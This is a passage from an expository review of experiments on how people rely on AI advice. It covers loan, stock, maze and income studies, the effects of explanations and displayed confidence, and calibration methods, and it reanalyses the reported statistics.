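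They may have been right about that, because Cau and Spano didn't assign confidence at random. Each score belonged to a particular application, and an application that a model classifies with high confidence may also be easy for a person to judge. Participants rated the high-confidence applications about 0.4 points easier on a seven-point scale. The score may have reassured them, or the applications may have been easier. The people who saw no AI decided the same eight applications, so their answers could help show which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't report them for each application. The next section returns to the effect of the score with a reanalysis of the loan data.

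A user could honestly rank the score low even if it did change decisions. Suppose a loan officer reads every application carefully and consults the AI only when she is torn. The application matters most to her overall, but the AI's score determines her decision in close cases, and an odds ratio reflects those changes.

### Counterfactuals and wrong predictions

Cau and Spano predicted that highlighting would produce the most accurate decisions, but no explanation style had a significant effect under the strict threshold they had set for testing several hypotheses at once. They then ran an unplanned analysis that accounted for whether the AI was right. They concluded from it that counterfactual explanations increased reliance on correct predictions and may have improved overall accuracy, but could sometimes confuse users when the AI was right.

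The coefficients suggest something different. For accuracy, Cau and Spano report a main effect of counterfactuals of +0.87 in log-odds and an interaction with a correct AI of −0.84. The main effect applies only when the AI is wrong, because that is the regression's reference level. When the AI is correct, the effect is the sum of the two, or +0.03.

Cau and Spano don't state whether right or wrong predictions are the reference level, but it can be inferred from their separate figures for reliance. In a yes/no task, rejecting a wrong prediction means choosing the right answer, so any effect on accuracy must also appear in reliance, with the same sign for right predictions and the opposite sign for wrong ones. The accuracy coefficients therefore imply an interaction for reliance of about +0.90 if wrong predictions are the reference level, or −0.90 if right predictions are. Cau and Spano report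 +0.98, so wrong predictions must be the reference level.

Counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong. If 20% of users would have rejected a wrong prediction without a counterfactual, about 37% would have done so with one. When the AI was right, the effect was 0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03, or practically nothing. Counterfactuals seem to have helped people reject wrong predictions without making them more or less likely to follow right ones.

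The evidence for this is thin, though it would be an unusually good result for an explanation. The data come from about 48 people and three wrong predictions, and the interaction (p = .013) missed the researchers' own threshold of .01. Direct comparisons between the six versions of the interface found no significant differences in accuracy. It is also unclear which group the +0.87 compares counterfactuals with, though the methods section names the group without AI as the baseline. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than highlighting. If counterfactuals do help, it may be because they give the user something to compare with the real applicant.

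### Following the AI on the stock market

In their stock-trading study, Cau and colleagues asked 184 people to make four decisions each about whether to buy a share, or whether to sell one they already held. About half had never traded, and the rest had little experience. Participants saw a price chart with five indicators, such as volatility and the tone of economic news. They also saw the AI's forecast of whether the price would be higher in a week, its confidence and, in three of the four decisions, an explanation. The models were right about 71% of the time on test data, but the researchers again picked harder cases for the experiment, and half of the forecasts participants saw were wrong.

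The AI ranked higher than in the loan study. When AI confidence was high, the charts and the AI information tied for first, ahead of the explanation. When it was low, the charts came first, the AI information second and the explanation third. In their later paper, Cau and Spano interpret these rankings as a sign that people look to the AI for more guidance as decisions become more uncertain.

The trades themselves don't fit that interpretation well. The stock-trading paper reports only some of the rates at which people agreed with the AI, but its regression coefficients make it possible to work out the others. Averaged over the explanation styles, the figures compare with the loan study as follows:

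| | Loans | Stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked first at low AI confidence | Loan attributes | Charts |
| Ranked first at high AI confidence | Loan attributes | Charts and AI information |
| Low-confidence predictions followed | 61% | about 44% |
| High-confidence predictions followed | 84% | about 49% |
| Right predictions followed | 69% | about 43% |
| Wrong predictions followed | 77% | about 50% |
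| Final decisions right | 52% | about 46% |

Loan participants ranked the AI below the application but followed the AI's advice most of the time. Stock traders ranked a confident AI equal to the charts, then agreed with about half of its forecasts, as we would expect if they had ignored it and tossed a coin. We can therefore infer little from people's rankings about how often they follow the AI.

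Part of the reason is that Cau and colleagues asked how much each element had helped, and someone can find a forecast helpful without following it. A trader who distrusts the AI may treat a confident "buy" as a reason to check the chart for warning signs. If some traders react this way and others follow the forecast, average agreement will be close to half even though the AI influenced everyone.

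Agreement also varied widely within that average. Among people who saw no explanation, high AI confidence raised agreement with wrong forecasts from about 37% to 63%, while agreement with right forecasts fell from 46% to 39%. Among people who saw highlighting or rules, agreement with right forecasts was higher when the AI's confidence was high. Cau and colleagues conclude that these two styles help users judge a confident AI, but accuracy was only 52.5% with highlighting and 50.5% with rules, compared with 43% with examples. None of these results suggests that novices could tell a good forecast from a bad one.

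### When people answer before they see the AI

The loan and stock studies both used a one-step workflow. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2025) used a two-step workflow. In it, 283 people predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, based on a table of grades, family background and debts. The AI was right about 11 of the 15.

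Participants were right 65.5% of the time on their own and 72.3% of the time after seeing the AI's prediction, which only brought them level with the AI's own 73%. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, they switched 43% of the time (48% when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong). These rates imply that the AI was right in nearly two-thirds of the disagreements. Participants could partly tell right predictions from wrong ones, but they kept their own answer more often than the AI's accuracy justified.

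Spillner and colleagues found that people were 18% less likely to give up their first answer for each doubling of the time they had spent on it. Slower answers were no better, since first answers were right between 63% and 67% of the time whether people had taken less than two seconds or more than twenty. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people grow attached to a choice they have thought about. Asking users to think before they see the AI's advice could therefore make them reject good advice as well as bad.

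Participants also paid little attention to the explanations, spending less than five seconds on one in 45% of cases. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling readers to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. However, the AI had agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, and people generally spent only about half as long on its advice when it agreed with them. They may have read more carefully when it disagreed.

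Some explanations still changed people's minds, though all gave the same information about which data had driven the prediction. The odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with a written explanation as with none, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart, while highlighting made no significant difference. The estimates for text and bar charts are very imprecise, and the one for text could be anywhere from 2 to 22. Among people with no experience of AI, text persuaded almost as many to switch when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%).

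If the same is true of loans, a user could rank the explanation second in importance without reading much of it, because seeing that the AI gave reasons may be enough.

### Why people hold on to their own reading

Psychologists knew long before these experiments that people give too little weight to advice. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Yaniv and Kleinberger called this egocentric discounting. Their participants moved their estimates towards the advice but gave it less weight than their own opinion.

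This makes estimates less accurate than they could be when the adviser is as good as the person taking the advice. If both make errors of the same typical size and these errors are unrelated, one's overestimate will often offset the other's underestimate. Compared with ignoring the advice, splitting the difference (a weight of advice of 0.5) halves the average squared error, while a weight of 0.3 reduces it by 42%. If the adviser is more accurate, the ideal weight is higher than 0.5.

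The usual explanation for egocentric discounting is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. A person who has just studied an applicant's income and credit history can recall why they seemed acceptable, but an AI's "reject" comes without reasons. An explanation is meant to supply them, which may be why so many people in the student experiment changed their minds after reading a paragraph of text. Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. The same could happen to an AI, since its users are bound to see some of its mistakes.

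Having people talk while they decide is a more direct way to find out how they weigh their own view. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, with 26 people on two tasks, one with tabular data and one with text. They define intuition as any belief or rule of thumb that a person brings to the decision, and they identified three ways it led people to overrule the AI.

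In the first, the person had a strong view of the outcome before considering the advice, and the AI contradicted it. In the second, the explanation gave weight to features that the person thought shouldn't matter. For example, a loan officer might see that the AI had given a lot of weight to the applicant's marital status. In the third, the person believed that the AI couldn't handle this kind of case, perhaps because the table left out something important.

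The person weighs the instance against the prediction only in the first of these. In the other two, they use what they know to judge the AI's advice. Ranking the instance, prediction and explanation can't separate these, since a user who reads the explanation to look for mistakes relies on both the explanation and their own knowledge of the case.

Chen and colleagues found that feature-based explanations, such as highlighting, didn't improve people's decisions and made them follow more wrong predictions. Example-based explanations reduced over-reliance and helped people do better than either they or the AI could alone. These examples showed the AI's prediction for each similar case beside the true outcome, so users could see when the AI had been wrong. The examples in the digit, loan and stock experiments didn't show users where the AI had failed, and in the digit experiment they seemed to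 mislead people.

This was a small study of unusual people. Most had graduate degrees, and 42% called themselves experts in machine learning. Chen and colleagues also warn that talking aloud may have made participants think harder. The study is good evidence of how people can overrule an AI, but weaker evidence of how often hurried users do so.

### When the instance should come first

Whether people are right to trust their own reading of a case depends on how accurate they and the AI are when they disagree. Suppose a loan officer is right 70% of the time on her own, an AI is right 83% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The AI will be right and the officer wrong in 0.83 × 0.30, or about 25%, of cases, and the reverse will happen in 0.17 × 0.70, or about 12%. When they disagree, the AI is about twice as likely to be right, so without further information she should accept its answer.

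If the AI is right only 62.5% of the time, as it was for the requests in the loan study, the two figures become 19% and 26%, and the same officer should keep her own answer. An inflated accuracy figure can therefore make a sensible habit of relying on the instance look like a mistake, or persuade people to abandon it. This reasoning doesn't justify the choices of the participants in the loan study, though. They were right in only 31% of the cases where they overruled the AI, so they were much worse judges than this officer.

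The officer's average accuracy also matters less than what she knows about a particular applicant. Suppose she has phoned the employer and learned that the applicant lost his job last week, while the AI has only the application form. If this makes her 95% reliable on this request and the AI is 83% accurate, she is about four times as likely as the AI to be right when they disagree, so she should overrule it.

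The loan participants had no such information. They saw the same eleven attributes as the AI and knew little about lending. The stock traders were in a similar position. Readers of handwritten digits had a better reason to trust themselves, because most people have years of practice with handwriting and may recognise a sloppy 7 that a model misreads. People put the instance first in all of these tasks, though their reasons for doing so were not equally good.

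Professional radiologists are a useful comparison because they have both expertise and extra information. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that varied whether radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information about the patient, which the AI hadn't used. The contextual information improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but the AI's predictions didn't do so consistently, even though they contained useful information.

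Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues compared the radiologists' judgments with those of an ideal decision-maker who combined the same evidence correctly, and found two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated the two as separate evidence, though both came largely from the same X-ray. The researchers concluded that, unless someone can correct these errors, it is usually better to assign a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have the radiologist decide with the AI's help.

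The second error can make people overconfident when the AI agrees with them. If the loan officer with 70% accuracy and the AI with 83% make unrelated mistakes, they will both be right in 58% of cases and both be wrong in 5%, so an answer they share will be right about 92% of the time. But if the same misleading applications fool both of them, they might both be wrong in 10% of cases. With the same individual accuracies, they will then both be right in 63%, and a shared answer will be right only 86% of the time. An officer who treats the AI's agreement as an independent second opinion will be 6 points too confident in the shared answer, even if she has judged her own accuracy and the AI's correctly.

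## What showing the AI's confidence does

A loan officer who disagrees with the AI needs to know how likely the AI is to be right about this applicant. The model's overall accuracy isn't enough to judge this, because some applications are much harder to classify than others. Designers therefore display the AI's confidence in each prediction. Cau and colleagues recommended this after participants in their experiments with digits and reviews failed to notice when the AI was uncertain.

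### How a model produces a confidence figure

Most classifiers compute a score before they give an answer. A random forest can use the share of its trees that vote for the answer as its score. A neural network combines its inputs into a total and converts that total to a number between 0 and 1. If the score for "will repay" is 0.83, the screen can show "accept, 83% confident".

A confidence score of 83% does not guarantee that 83% of the predictions with that score are right, and neural networks often give scores that are too high. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that forecasts a 90% chance of rain for a set of days when it rains on only 70% of them.

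Developers can correct the scores afterwards. They take cases that the model hasn't seen, compare its scores with the known outcomes, and work out a conversion. The simplest method, binning, groups cases with similar scores and replaces each score with the share of positive outcomes in its group. Isotonic regression, which Nizri and colleagues used, assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of a positive outcome. It cut the expected calibration error of their rain model from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points, and that of their loan model from 6.4 to 0.6. The models' accuracy hardly changed, because the conversion rarely changes a model's answer.

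Showing a calibrated confidence score helps only if the score also tends to be higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong, and if users have a better option than the AI's answer when its confidence is low.

### More switching, no better decisions

That last requirement explains the result of an early experiment on displayed confidence. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to judge whether individuals in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. After 20 practice cases, participants answered alone for each of 40 more, then chose between their own answer and the AI's. Half saw the AI's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated.

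People who saw the AI's confidence switched to its prediction more often (p = .035), mainly when that confidence was above 80%. People who didn't see it switched about equally often at every confidence level. The same pattern appeared among participants who had to decide whether to hand the case to the AI without seeing its prediction. People therefore used the confidence information as its designers intended, but their final answers were no more accurate.

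Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 75% of the time. The AI was more accurate than they were at every level of its confidence, including the lowest, so someone who knew only the confidence figure should always have accepted its answer. A low figure was a good reason to doubt the AI's answer, but not to prefer one's own. When the AI's confidence was high, switching to its answer helped, but people seldom disagreed with it.

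Zhang and colleagues suggest that showing the model's confidence would help more if users knew things the model didn't. They tested this by hiding marital status from the model for half of the participants, which made no significant difference. But the model was only about one percentage point less accurate without it, so knowing it gave participants little advantage. With 36 people in each group of the main comparison, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from showing confidence.

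*Why not both?* (2025) used the census data again, with the salary threshold raised to $100,000 to allow for inflation. Its 112 participants judged 16 cases alone and again with help from a model that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the model's prediction, and a second also saw its probability. A third saw both of these and the model's recall for each salary class, which is the share of people in that class whom the model identifies correctly. The fourth saw all of this and the importance of each attribute.

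The three groups that saw probabilities finished significantly above the model's 75% accuracy, and the group that saw only the prediction didn't. But the groups already differed before they received any help, so the displayed probabilities may not explain this result. The two groups with the most information started out more accurate and didn't improve significantly, while the group that saw only the prediction improved the most.

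People gained most when they were unsure and the model was confident. This was also true of the group that never saw the model's confidence, so showing it can't be the whole reason. A confident model is more often right, and an unsure person has more to gain from it.

Showing recall rates changed behaviour more visibly. When people were unsure and the model was confident, those who saw only probabilities switched in 60% of cases if the model predicted a lower salary and 57% if it predicted a higher one. Those who also saw recall rates switched in 89% and 41% of cases, respectively. The paper interprets this as a sensible response to the model's weak record on high earners, though it didn't test the difference statistically.

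But recall measures the share of a class that the model identifies, not how often its predictions of that class are right. The model identified 91% of the people who earned less than $100,000. Half of the people whose salaries were predicted in the experiment earned more than that, so if the 91% held for these cases, an overall accuracy of 75% would mean that the model identified 59% of the high earners. Among 100 people from each class, it would then predict a high salary for 59 high earners and 9 low earners, so its high-salary predictions would be right 87% of the time. It would predict a lower salary for 91 low earners and 41 high earners, so those predictions would be right 69% of the time. On these assumptions, participants became more suspicious of the high-salary predictions even though they were more reliable.

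### How strong the cue is

Displayed confidence had a larger effect on loan and hiring decisions. In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) reanalysed data from 242 people, 146 from their loan study and 96 from a study of screening job applicants. Across 1,066 decisions where the AI was right, high confidence multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.8. For people who saw an explanation of the model's general rules, the coefficients imply that correct decisions rose from 49% to 73%.

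This is weaker evidence for displaying confidence than it seems, because the AI was right in all of these decisions. The result shows only that people followed high-confidence predictions more often, which would hurt them whenever the prediction was wrong.

Neither the original loan study nor the reanalysis shows whether the score reassured people or the high-confidence cases were easier. An experiment could test this by showing different scores for the same application.

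Cau and Spano also looked at cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence. They report that people with low need for cognition copied fewer wrong answers when shown an explanation of the individual prediction than when shown the model's general rules, and that the reverse was true for people with high need for cognition. A designer might conclude that analytical users need different explanations from everyone else.

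The evidence is too weak for that, because it consists of 133 decisions and an interaction with p = .041. The odds ratio is 5.2, but its standard error is consistent with values from about 1.1 to 25. Each of the 146 loan participants judged one such case, so the analysis must have left out some decisions.

The percentages in the text don't match the regression table either. According to the text, copying fell from 28% to 11% among people with low need for cognition and rose from 17% to 24% among the others. The regression coefficients, with the hiring task as the baseline, imply a fall from 81% to 62% and a rise from 67% to 80%. The text's figures are too low to fit the loan task, where 72% of all participants followed the wrong low-confidence prediction. Both versions show changes in the same direction, but someone should replicate the result before anyone designs an interface around it.

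### When the AI overstates or understates its confidence

If people follow confident predictions more often, a miscalibrated confidence figure should mislead them. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* by asking 126 people which of three cities a photo showed. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups of 42, and only its average stated confidence differed.

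| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy | Participants who noticed the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 11.9 points | no mismatch |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points | 26% |

Participants were about five points less accurate when the AI's displayed confidence was ten points too high or too low. They followed more wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected more good advice from the underconfident one. Asked whether the AI's confidence was too low, about right or too high, most said it was about right, so they identified the mismatch less than a third of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Their trust ratings also didn't differ significantly between the groups, although their behaviour did.

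They would have had trouble noticing, because even someone who learns the right answer after every photo needs many photos to detect a gap of ten points. An AI that is right 80% of the time has about a one-in-five chance of getting 14 or fewer right out of 20, so a score of 14 is only weak evidence that its true accuracy is 70%.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants during practice whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, gave them feedback on each answer and reported the AI's overall performance. About three-quarters now recognised the mismatch between the AI's confidence and its accuracy, but the participants' own gain in accuracy didn't improve significantly.

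The warning made people trust the AI less in general. Among those with the overconfident AI, average trust in its predictions was 4.4, compared with 5.2 in the first experiment, even though the predictions were as accurate as before. They followed wrong advice less often but also rejected good advice more often. People with the underconfident AI also trusted its answers less, although learning that it understated its accuracy should have made them trust its answers more. They apparently took a wrong confidence figure as a sign of a bad model.

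### Learning to correct the figure

Experience may work better than a warning. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people 50 trials to learn what an AI's confidence meant. On each trial, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw which colour the AI said had the most dots and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the outcome. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning from the confidence figure. The AI was right half the time.

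In the standard condition, the AI was usually right when its confidence was above 50%. The threshold was 75% for the overconfident AI and 25% for the underconfident one. In the reversed condition, the AI was usually right when its confidence was low.

| Condition | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
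| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, participants accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end. They finished about as accurate as people with the standard AI. The reversed confidence figure was much harder to learn. In that condition, 44% of participants were right no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions.

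Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a model of how people convert the stated confidence *c* into their own estimate *v* of the chance that the AI is right:

log(*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the person's baseline trust and *w* their sensitivity to the figure. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 trusts the AI exactly as much as the figure indicates. After each trial, *b* and *w* change in proportion to how surprising the outcome was.

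The average participant began with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69, and so treated a stated confidence of 50% as about 65%. With the overconfident AI, *b* fell to −1.9 and *w* rose to nearly 3, so participants went from treating a stated 60% as about 71% to treating it as about 33%. With the reversed AI, successful learners ended with a negative *w*. The others ended with a *w* near zero, so they had stopped relying on the stated confidence but hadn't learned to reverse it.

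These results look more hopeful than those with the city photos, but the learning task was far easier. Li and Steyvers report distributions that imply the overconfident AI was right about 1% of the time when it stated 60% confidence, 26% when it stated 70% and 95% when it stated 80%. Its stated confidence was badly calibrated but had excellent resolution, so participants only had to learn that the line between mostly wrong and mostly right answers now fell between 70% and 80%. Real models rarely separate their right and wrong answers so sharply.

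Participants also had no opinion of their own to defend, and they received feedback within seconds, whereas a loan officer may wait years to learn whether an applicant repaid. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that delayed feedback would make learning harder and that they tested only one session.

### Why a calibrated figure can still mislead

Calibration is an average over many cases, so a confidence figure can be right on average but wrong for the cases a particular user feels hopeful or doubtful about. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved that, as a result, even a rational user can be unable to make the best decisions with a perfectly calibrated AI.

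"Rational" here means that greater confidence never makes the user less willing to say yes. An officer who would approve a loan when she and the AI are both 70% confident of repayment should also approve it when both are 80% confident. An invented example shows how this reasonable habit can fail. The officer is either doubtful or hopeful about each of 400 applicants, and the AI estimates each applicant's chance of repayment at either 40% or 60%.

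| | AI states 40% | AI states 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Officer doubtful | 10 of 100 repay | 80 of 100 repay |
| Officer hopeful | 70 of 100 repay | 40 of 100 repay |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the 200 applicants it scores at 40% repay, as do 120 of the 200 it scores at 60%. The officer's judgment is also informative, because 55% of the applicants she feels hopeful about repay, compared with only 45% of the others.

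The problem is in the bottom right cell. The officer and the AI may both favour an applicant because of a high stated income, which some applicants exaggerate. When only the officer favours the applicant, she may know about a new job that isn't on the form. When only the AI does, it may have correctly given little weight to a gap in the credit history that worries her.

The best rule is to approve an applicant when exactly one of the two signals, the officer's own view or the AI's confidence, is favourable. This gives 300 right decisions out of 400, or 75%. But it requires the officer to reject an applicant they view favourably because the AI's confidence has gone up. The best rule that avoids this is to approve an applicant when at least one signal is favourable, which gives 280 right decisions, or 70%.

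Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the AI's confidence "aligned" with the user's if a positive outcome never becomes less likely as either confidence rises. They prove that at least one rational rule is then optimal. A developer can align the two by calibrating the AI separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, the AI would show 10% or 80% when the officer is doubtful, and 70% or 40% when she is hopeful. She could then approve everyone above 50% and reach the full 75%. She would have to give her opinion before seeing the AI's confidence, and two officers might see different figures for the same applicant.

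To see whether alignment matters in practice, the researchers reanalysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people from the experiments behind *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*. The participants judged paintings, sarcastic comments, city photos and incomes. Their confidence in an answer rose with the AI's confidence in it, whatever they had thought at first. The city task was the only one that came close to alignment, with a single violation, and the only one in which people with AI help outperformed the AI. The income task had the worst alignment.

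The four tasks also varied in subject, difficulty and the quality of the AI, so they can't show that alignment caused this difference. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge this and advise caution, since they didn't compare an aligned and an unaligned AI on the same task. They later ran a card-game experiment with 703 people, some of whom saw AI confidence that the researchers had adjusted to improve alignment. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) reports that closer alignment again went with better decisions.

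The 2026 paper also examines how quickly someone could learn the best rule. It measures regret, the total shortfall compared with a person who knew the rule from the start. Suppose there are *H* levels of user confidence, *A* levels of AI confidence and *T* decisions. In the worst case, regret grows at least in proportion to √(*H* × *A* × *T*). Under perfect alignment, a suitable learning method can keep regret from growing faster than in proportion to √(*H* × *T* × log *T*), regardless of *A*.

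When the AI's confidence isn't aligned with the user's, the user has to learn each combination of the two separately. With four levels of user confidence and ten of AI confidence, there are 40 combinations. With aligned confidence, the user needs to learn only four cut-offs, one for each level of their own confidence. Corvelo Benz and colleagues ran learning algorithms on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Methods that assumed cut-offs learned faster than one that didn't, except on the income task.

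These simulations involved no people, so they show what an algorithm that remembers every case can achieve. The mathematics also assumes that the user always learns the outcome, but a bank, for example, never finds out whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

### Adjusting the figure to human psychology

Nizri and colleagues propose to change the displayed number for a different reason. They argue that people don't take probabilities at face value, so even a calibrated figure has the wrong effect. Their starting point is prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little:

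perceived probability = *p*^γ ÷ (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, an estimate for US respondents that Nizri and colleagues use, people perceive a stated 90% as 79% and a stated 10% as 17%. Running the formula backwards corrects for this. If the real chance is 79%, the screen should show about 90% so that people perceive it as 79%.

They tested this with 150 people who decided whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of a rain forecast, and 175 who decided on loans. Each person saw 20 cases with one of five versions of the AI's confidence score, including the raw score, the calibrated score, and the calibrated score with the psychological correction. Calibration alone made little difference to how closely people's decisions tracked the model's predictions. Adding the correction made decisions track the predictions significantly more closely than calibration alone did in both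 tasks, but people did not report higher trust.

However, Nizri and colleagues didn't measure whether people made better decisions. Closer tracking is an improvement only if people had been giving the model too little weight. They often do, and Nizri and colleagues cite an earlier study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people became more accurate when the AI overstated its confidence. But in the city-photo experiment, people used the AI's advice more and benefited less from it when the AI stated 80% confidence and was right 70% of the time. That overstatement was about as large as the one the correction introduces at the upper end of the scale.

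The correction may also wear off. Participants in *Learning to Trust* learned within 50 trials that an AI was overstating its confidence, and adjusted for it. If users of a corrected display did the same, they would discount the exaggerated figures, and the designer would have to exaggerate further to keep the effect.

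## What explanations do to acceptance and to users' certainty

An explanation should give users something they can judge for themselves, whereas they can only believe or doubt an AI's confidence figure. Explanations can make people more willing to accept a prediction in at least three ways, but only one involves judging whether the prediction is right.

An explanation may let users check the AI's answer. Users may also take it as a sign that the AI is generally competent. Or it may give them a feeling of understanding that makes them surer of their decision without improving it.

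Users who can check the AI's answer against its explanation will reject more wrong predictions and keep the right ones. Users who treat any explanation as a sign of competence will accept more predictions of both kinds, and the explanation's content will hardly matter. An explanation that makes people feel they understand the AI should make them more certain whether or not the prediction is right, especially if it is easy to read. It won't always make them agree with the AI, since people who think they understand the AI's method may also think they can do better.

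Checking an explanation works only if explanations look different when the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI's predictions are right for 80 of 100 loan applicants, and a loan officer finds the attributes highlighted by the explanation sensible for 72 of the 80 right predictions and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Since 72 of the 87 predictions with sensible highlights are right, seeing sensible highlights should raise her confidence in a prediction only from 80% to 83%. If it makes her 95% sure, the explanation has made her overconfident by 12 points. Odd-looking highlights are not much more useful, because 8 of the 13 predictions that have them are also right.

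### Checking a path through a maze

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) chose a task in which an explanation could show whether the AI was right. In five experiments with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze. It was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, which was a real solution when the suggested exit was right and went through a wall when it was wrong.

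The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it. In a 10-by-10 maze, finding the exit takes so little effort that a drawn path saves almost none. In a 50-by-50 maze, finding the exit is slow, but checking whether a drawn path crosses a wall is much quicker. The path should therefore reduce over-reliance most in the large mazes.

Everyone practised with feedback before working through the main set without it. The experiments produced these estimates, where a positive number means that the first condition had less over-reliance than the second:

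| Comparison | Maze | Reduction in over-reliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn path vs prediction only | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Drawn path vs prediction only | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Drawn path vs prediction only | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Drawn path vs written directions | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Drawn path vs written directions | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
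| Bonus of 50 cents vs 1 cent per correct answer | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

These estimates are probably in log-odds, the usual scale for yes/no outcomes. If so, the odds of following a wrong prediction in a hard maze were nearly six times as high without the path as with it. In an exploratory analysis, the path also made people's final answers more accurate in hard mazes. In the experiment with bonuses, the same comparison showed a larger reduction in over-reliance, of 2.47.

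The evidence that difficulty matters is weaker. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that the path made no difference in easy mazes, but the interval for those mazes is wide enough to include the effect they found in hard ones. They had also predicted a benefit in medium mazes and didn't find a clear one. In their main comparisons, they analyzed each maze size separately and didn't test whether the path's effect differed between sizes. The experiments show that a drawn path can prevent over-reliance in hard mazes, but they don't rule out a benefit in easier ones.

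The written directions gave the same route as the drawn path, but as a list of moves such as "left, up, right". To check them, a person had to trace each move on the maze. An exploratory analysis found no difference in over-reliance between written directions and no explanation, in mazes of any size. So the directions didn't make people trust the AI more, as they should have if people took any explanation as a sign of competence. They also didn't help people catch mistakes when checking was laborious.

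In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version, with three wrong AI predictions each. The result shows that people don't follow an AI they know to be wrong. But an AI that could mark where its answer breaks the rules could have used the same information to avoid the mistake.

People were also willing to give up some of their reward for explanations that saved them work. In repeated choices, 76 people picked between a maze with only the AI's prediction, for a fixed 100 credits, and one with an explanation, for a smaller reward that changed with their choices. They gave up about 19 more credits for a drawn path than for written directions, and about 17 more for a drawn path in a medium maze than in an easy one. The sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most ten cents, but the preferences fit the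 idea that people consider how much effort an explanation saves.

If people over-rely on AI partly because they choose not to put effort into checking it, designers can reduce over-reliance by making mistakes easier to find or by attaching more serious consequences to missing them. This would have less effect on people who accept wrong predictions because they can't tell they are wrong.

### What makes an answer checkable

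*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) extends the same idea to explanations in general. Researchers usually hope for complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation contributes to this only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer.

They compare useful explanations to the certificates that computer scientists use for certain hard problems. Finding out whether a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match can take an enormous number of attempts, but checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each connection once. A path through a maze is also easy to check. Such a check may work in only one direction, though, because a valid path proves that the maze has a solution, but a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that it has none.

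A text explanation can also let readers check the AI's answer immediately, for example by quoting a sentence from a trusted source that answers a factual question. Highlighted words in a review don't allow this, and neither does an explanation of a loan decision, because readers can't confirm from it that the applicant will repay.

Fok and Weld listed 29 combinations of study and task from earlier research. In five, explanations helped people working with AI outperform both people alone and the AI alone. These were the five that Fok and Weld classified as allowing verification. In three others, people and AI together also outperformed either alone, but either they did just as well without explanations or it was unclear whether the explanations had contributed. The remaining 21 showed no such improvement over both people alone and the AI alone.

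This pattern may look neater than it is, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when they already knew the results. They also describe verifiability as a matter of degree, which leaves room for judgment. A stronger test would have independent raters classify the explanations before seeing the results. The list does show that highlighting, by far the most common style in it, has a poor record.

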